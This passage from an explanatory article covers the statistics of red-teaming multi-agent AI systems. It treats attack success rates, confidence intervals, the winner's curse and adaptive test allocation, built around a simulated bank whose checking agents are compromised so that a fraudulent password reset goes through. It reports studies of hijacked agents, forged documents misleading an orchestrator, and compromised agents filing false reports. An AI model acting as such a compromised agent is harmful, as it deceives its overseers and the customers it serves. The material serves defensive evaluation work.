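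A tester who used the defender's ranking to choose targets would mostly attack protected channels and might report the 9.2%. To test a defence properly, the tester should choose targets after the defence is in place, knowing everything it covers.

### What a 0% result supports

Three of the four earlier methods scored 0% against Opus 4.7 in the simulated organisations, where MASTRIKE scored 61.8% on the same malicious tasks. Each zero was accurate, but it meant only that the system had not failed when the tester used that method on the chosen agents.

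Other 0% success rates have similar limits. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested an attack on multi-agent systems that browse the web. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with Claude 4.6, which recognised the suspicious pattern and warned about it in 92% of runs. The study left less recognisable attacks for future work, so its results don't show that Claude 4.6 would resist other attacks.

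A model that is safe in one setting may also be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

Results for Opus 5 show that a system can fail even if its main agent resists every attack in a separate test. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recorded an attack success rate of 0% for the model in 129 browser scenarios, and attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a different test. Both tests used malicious instructions. Wang and Mannby's systems also resisted such instructions wherever the researchers tried them, but their system with Opus 5 as its orchestrator failed in 75 of 180 runs when a weaker agent read forged documents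 that contained no instructions.

Finding no successful attacks is more informative after more attempts, but it is also less likely. CAISI and its partners analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

A system can also score zero because it can't carry out the harmful action. With Opus 4.7, the simulated sales system completed none of its legitimate deal-management tasks, so an attempt to push through an unauthorised deal might fail simply because the system can't manage deals. Before treating a zero as evidence of safety, the tester should check that the system can carry out a legitimate version of the same action.

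A properly worded result for the bank might be, "We compromised the identity and activity agents with this method on these 20 requests, and no password reset went through." This gives some confidence in the other checks when those two agents are compromised. It doesn't show what happens when the identity and device-trust agents are compromised together, which let a fraudulent reset through in Xu and colleagues' test.

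## Dividing test runs and reporting the result

Even if no password reset goes through in a test of 20 requests, the true attack success rate (ASR) could still be substantial. If each attack had a 14% chance of working, all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no successes in 20 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the true ASR is below about 14%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives 15% for 20 runs and 2% for 150.

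Results in the middle are even less certain. If 12 of 20 runs end in a reset, the measured ASR is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. These figures come from Wilson's formula,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider at 36% to 81%. By Wilson's formula, a second pair of agents with 8 successes in 20 would have an interval of 22% to 61%, so the tester couldn't be sure which pair was more dangerous.

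### Why the best-looking pair is overrated

This uncertainty turns into a bias when the tester picks the pair with the highest score. A system of 20 agents has 190 pairs. Suppose that every pair has a true ASR of 5% and the tester runs each one 20 times. The average pair succeeds once, but the chance that a given pair succeeds at least four times is

1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) = 0.016,

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three successes. Since 190 × 0.016 is about 3, roughly three pairs will show an ASR of 20% or more by chance. The top score will average about 22%, more than four times the true rate. If the tester ran the winning pair again on new tasks, the expected result would be 5%.

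Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also affects public rankings of AI models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a ranking of 173 systems on 500 software tasks. The two leaders scored 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 percentage points too high. On each of 14 benchmarks, they also chose the leader using half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points. Among systems of equal ability, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

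A tester can estimate the bias from the original results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the systems on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all the tasks. Subtracting a rescaled version of this excess reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. But the mathematical guarantee holds only for large numbers of tasks, so a tester with 20 runs per pair shouldn't rely on it.

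Another correction, called shrinkage, pulls extreme scores towards the average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested it on automated systems that keep whichever new version of themselves scores best. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but with 16 test items the estimates for particular settings were still up to 8.5 points off.

### Choosing on some tasks and scoring on others

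The simplest remedy is to choose the targets on one set of tasks and score them on another. Li and colleagues did this when they tested *MESA*. They split the tasks in half, used one half for choosing and the other for scoring, and then swapped the halves.

Swapping may select a different channel from each half, and the combined result then measures how well the selection method works, not how dangerous any particular channel is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for automated prompt tuning in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, between the score of the prompt that happened to win and the performance to expect from the whole search on new data. They fix the shortlist before evaluating it on a separate set of tasks. A tester who wants to tell the bank about one pair of agents should likewise fix the choice of pair before evaluating it on separate tasks.

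The new tasks also need to be really different. A password request with another customer's name may succeed or fail for the same reasons as the original, so it adds little information. Kaur uses a standard approximation for this:

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of runs in each group of similar tasks and ρ is the correlation between their results. In *MASTRIKE*, Xu and colleagues based the bank's 200 malicious cases on only ten scenarios, so m is 20. If ρ were 0.1, the cases would be worth about 69 independent ones. The margin of error on an ASR of 76% would then be about 10 percentage points instead of 6.

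Repeating the same task has the same drawback. If a tester runs 50 tasks three times each and ρ is 0.5, the 150 runs give only as much information as 75 independent runs. Repeats can show whether a particular success was a fluke, but new tasks usually improve the estimate more.

An attack that the tester revises after each failure should count as one trial, however many attempts it takes. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has completed only one independent trial.

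### Giving promising targets more runs

Testing every pair the same number of times uses many runs on pairs that never succeed. The tester can instead drop weak pairs in stages. With 15 pairs, the tester could run each pair ten times (150 runs), then run the seven most successful pairs 20 more times each (140 runs). Those seven would then have 30 runs each, and the total of 290 runs is slightly less than the 300 needed to run all 15 pairs 20 times. This approach risks dropping a dangerous pair too early. A pair with a true ASR of 30% has a 3% chance of no successes in ten runs, and a pair with a true ASR of 10% has a 35% chance.

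A more flexible method decides after every run what to test next. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on 70 scenarios for a simulated airline assistant. Their method, Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. For each scenario, keep a probability distribution for its failure rate, which becomes narrower as results come in.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
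3. Multiply each value by a score from 1 to 5 for how harmful a failure would be.
4. Run the scenario with the highest product, update its distribution and repeat.

Scenarios with few runs have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce a high value and get another run. The best version also used features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, to predict failures before the first run.

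With 50 runs, this version found 86% of the harm-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while equal allocation found 25%. A simpler rule, which usually ran the scenario with the highest product of observed failure rate and harm score, found 82%, so most of the improvement didn't require the more complicated method. The adaptive methods had a smaller advantage at 700 runs, where they found nearly everything and equal allocation found 81%.

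Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed recorded runs of one assistant, which used the old GPT-4o model, so the gain may differ for pairs of compromised agents. Adaptive testing can also reach a given precision with fewer tasks. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks for coding agents, adaptive task creation needed 244 tasks to reach a target precision, while random creation needed 328.

Adaptive testing can bias the estimated ASR downward for a pair that is unlucky in its first few runs, because that pair gets few further runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few runs is unexamined rather than safe. A tester can guard against this bias by reserving some runs for targets chosen at random instead of by ranking.

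### A 1,000-run plan for the bank

Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs to find out whether compromising two of the bank's six checking agents can lead to a fraudulent password reset:

| Part | Runs | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 300 | All 15 pairs, on the same 20 tasks |
| Scoring | 450 | The best three pairs, on 150 new tasks |
| Random share | 250 | Larger groups of checking agents, and single channels |

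**Screening.** These runs are usually enough to find a pair that stands out. If one pair has a true ASR of 30% and the other 14 have 10%, the strongest pair reaches the top three about 90% of the time. Smaller differences are harder to detect. The tester shouldn't report the winning pair's screening score as its ASR, because a pair chosen for its high score is likely to have a true ASR below that score.

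Suppose the best pair succeeded in 12 of its 20 screening runs and then in 75 of 150 scoring runs. The tester should report an ASR of 50%, with an interval of 42% to 58%. If a pair never succeeds in 150 runs, its true ASR is probably below 2%. The plan can't reliably rank two pairs whose ASRs are within about ten points. Reporting only the highest of the three scores also tends to overstate the ASR slightly, because of the winner's curse. If all three pairs had a true ASR of 50%, the highest score would average between 53% and 54%.

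**Random share.** The tester could spend 125 runs on larger groups and 125 on channels, choosing a new target at random for each run. There are 42 groups of three or more checking agents, and any particular three agents appear together in 8 of them. If those three could force a reset 70% of the time but no two of them could, the screening runs would miss the weakness, but the tester would expect about 17 successes in the 125 random runs on larger groups.

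Each pair also appears in 15 of the 42 larger groups, so the tester should first set aside successes that a known dangerous pair could explain. The tester should also report results for larger groups separately from the main result, because they apply only to an attacker who can compromise more than two agents.

For the channels, the tester would leave out the two that connect the account-access agent to its coordinator, since altering an order on either could trigger the reset directly. That would leave 26 channels. If one of these had an ASR of 60% and the others zero, 125 random runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If that channel's ASR were 20%, the chance would fall to 62%. Each channel would get only about five runs, too few to estimate its ASR, so a success would be a reason to test that channel again.

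The plan leaves other weaknesses untested because the tester never compromises an orchestrator or alters two channels at once, and all 1,000 runs involve one kind of request.

### Worst case and average risk

The 50% in the example is the worst case found among pairs. It applies to an attacker who knows which pair to choose and can compromise both agents. The true worst case may be higher, because the screening could have missed a stronger pair or the tester could have written a better attack.

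The average risk depends on which targets an attacker is likely to reach:

average risk = Σ q(S) × ASR(S),

where q(S) is the chance that the attacker compromises group S. Suppose the other 14 pairs had 14 successes between them during screening. With the best pair's 12, that makes 26 successes in 300 runs, or 8.7%. This is a fair estimate for an attacker who is equally likely to compromise any pair, because the tester ran every pair the same number of times. The screening runs give a poor estimate for the winner but a good one for the average.

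Real attackers are rarely equally likely to reach every pair. For the safeguard employee described earlier, q is zero for any pair that includes the identity agent. The tester should report the average for a few named attackers and state the assumptions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper, Barocas and others, 2026) similarly recommends defining a probability distribution over the attacker's goals before calculating an ASR.

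Combining screening and scoring runs gives a misleading figure. If the other two finalists succeeded in 15 of their 300 scoring runs, the combined total would be 116 successes in 750 runs, or 15.5%. That rate is neither the worst case nor the average, and it would change if the tester gave the best pair more runs.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured a similar effect with coding agents. One agent failed 53.0% of the tasks that a language model had selected as difficult, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Selecting difficult tasks was a good way to find failures, but it greatly overstated the agent's overall failure rate.

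### Comparing ASRs from different tests

A tester may want to compare the bank's 50% with a published figure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the comparison makes sense only if both ASRs estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They found that well-known studies often violate one of these conditions.

One study reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the older attack got only one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any special attack, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised attacks in another study reached 88% on the same model, though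 with a different judge.

Errors by the judge can also create a difference where none exists. The expected ASR is

measured ASR = (true ASR × detection rate) + [(1 − true ASR) × false alarm rate].

Suppose two systems both have a true ASR of 50%. On one, the judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the other, those rates are 76% and 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the difference in measured ASR. The bank can avoid much of this error by checking its records for an actual reset.

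### What to report

Readers need enough detail to work out what the ASR means. For the bank, that would include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | The bank resets a password to one the attacker chose |
| Candidates | Six checking agents and 26 channels |
| Exclusions | The account-access agent and its two channels, all orchestrators, and any shared memory |
| Selection rule | Screen every pair, then score the three with the most successes on new tasks |
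| Compromise budget | Two agents in the main test, with larger groups reported separately |
| Runs per target | 20 per pair for screening and 150 for each finalist, with one attempt per run |
| Result | 75 of 150 for the best pair, or 50% (95% interval 42% to 58%) |
| Failed attacks | Every pair that never succeeded, and every run in which the manipulation did not work |
| System version | Models, instructions, tools, channels, approval rules, defences and test dates |

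The numbers of harmful outcomes and trials matter as much as the percentages. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced AI models and found only one result reported with both exact numbers.

The tester should publish the ASR both with and without runs in which a compromised agent did not follow the tester's instructions, and say which figure is the main result. Suppose that in 30 of the best pair's 150 runs, one of the agents reported honestly despite being told not to. The ASR is 50% if those runs count and 62.5% if they are left out. The lower figure measures how often the whole attack succeeds, while the higher one measures how often it succeeds when both agents give false reports.

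If no attack succeeds, the report should also show that the attack method can find a weakness when one exists. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same attack on a system with a known vulnerability, such as a copy of the bank whose orchestrator ignores warnings. Suppose an attack method works on 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the bank is vulnerable by nine. If the method still works on 90% of vulnerable systems but also works on 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5.

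### When to redo the ranking

A ranking applies to the system and tasks that produced it. Li and colleagues advise refreshing their ranking after any change to an individual component. For the bank, such changes include a new language model, different instructions or tools, a new channel or a change in the approval rules. A new defence also calls for a new ranking, since *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that rankings based on past success rates became less reliable when the defence changed. So does a different kind of request or a different definition of failure.

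A small check may be enough after a minor update. The tester could rerun the best pair on 20 tasks. If its true ASR were still 50%, it would succeed five times or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a result that low would justify repeating the full screening. A normal result doesn't rule out a new weakness elsewhere, so the tester should also run some of the other pairs.
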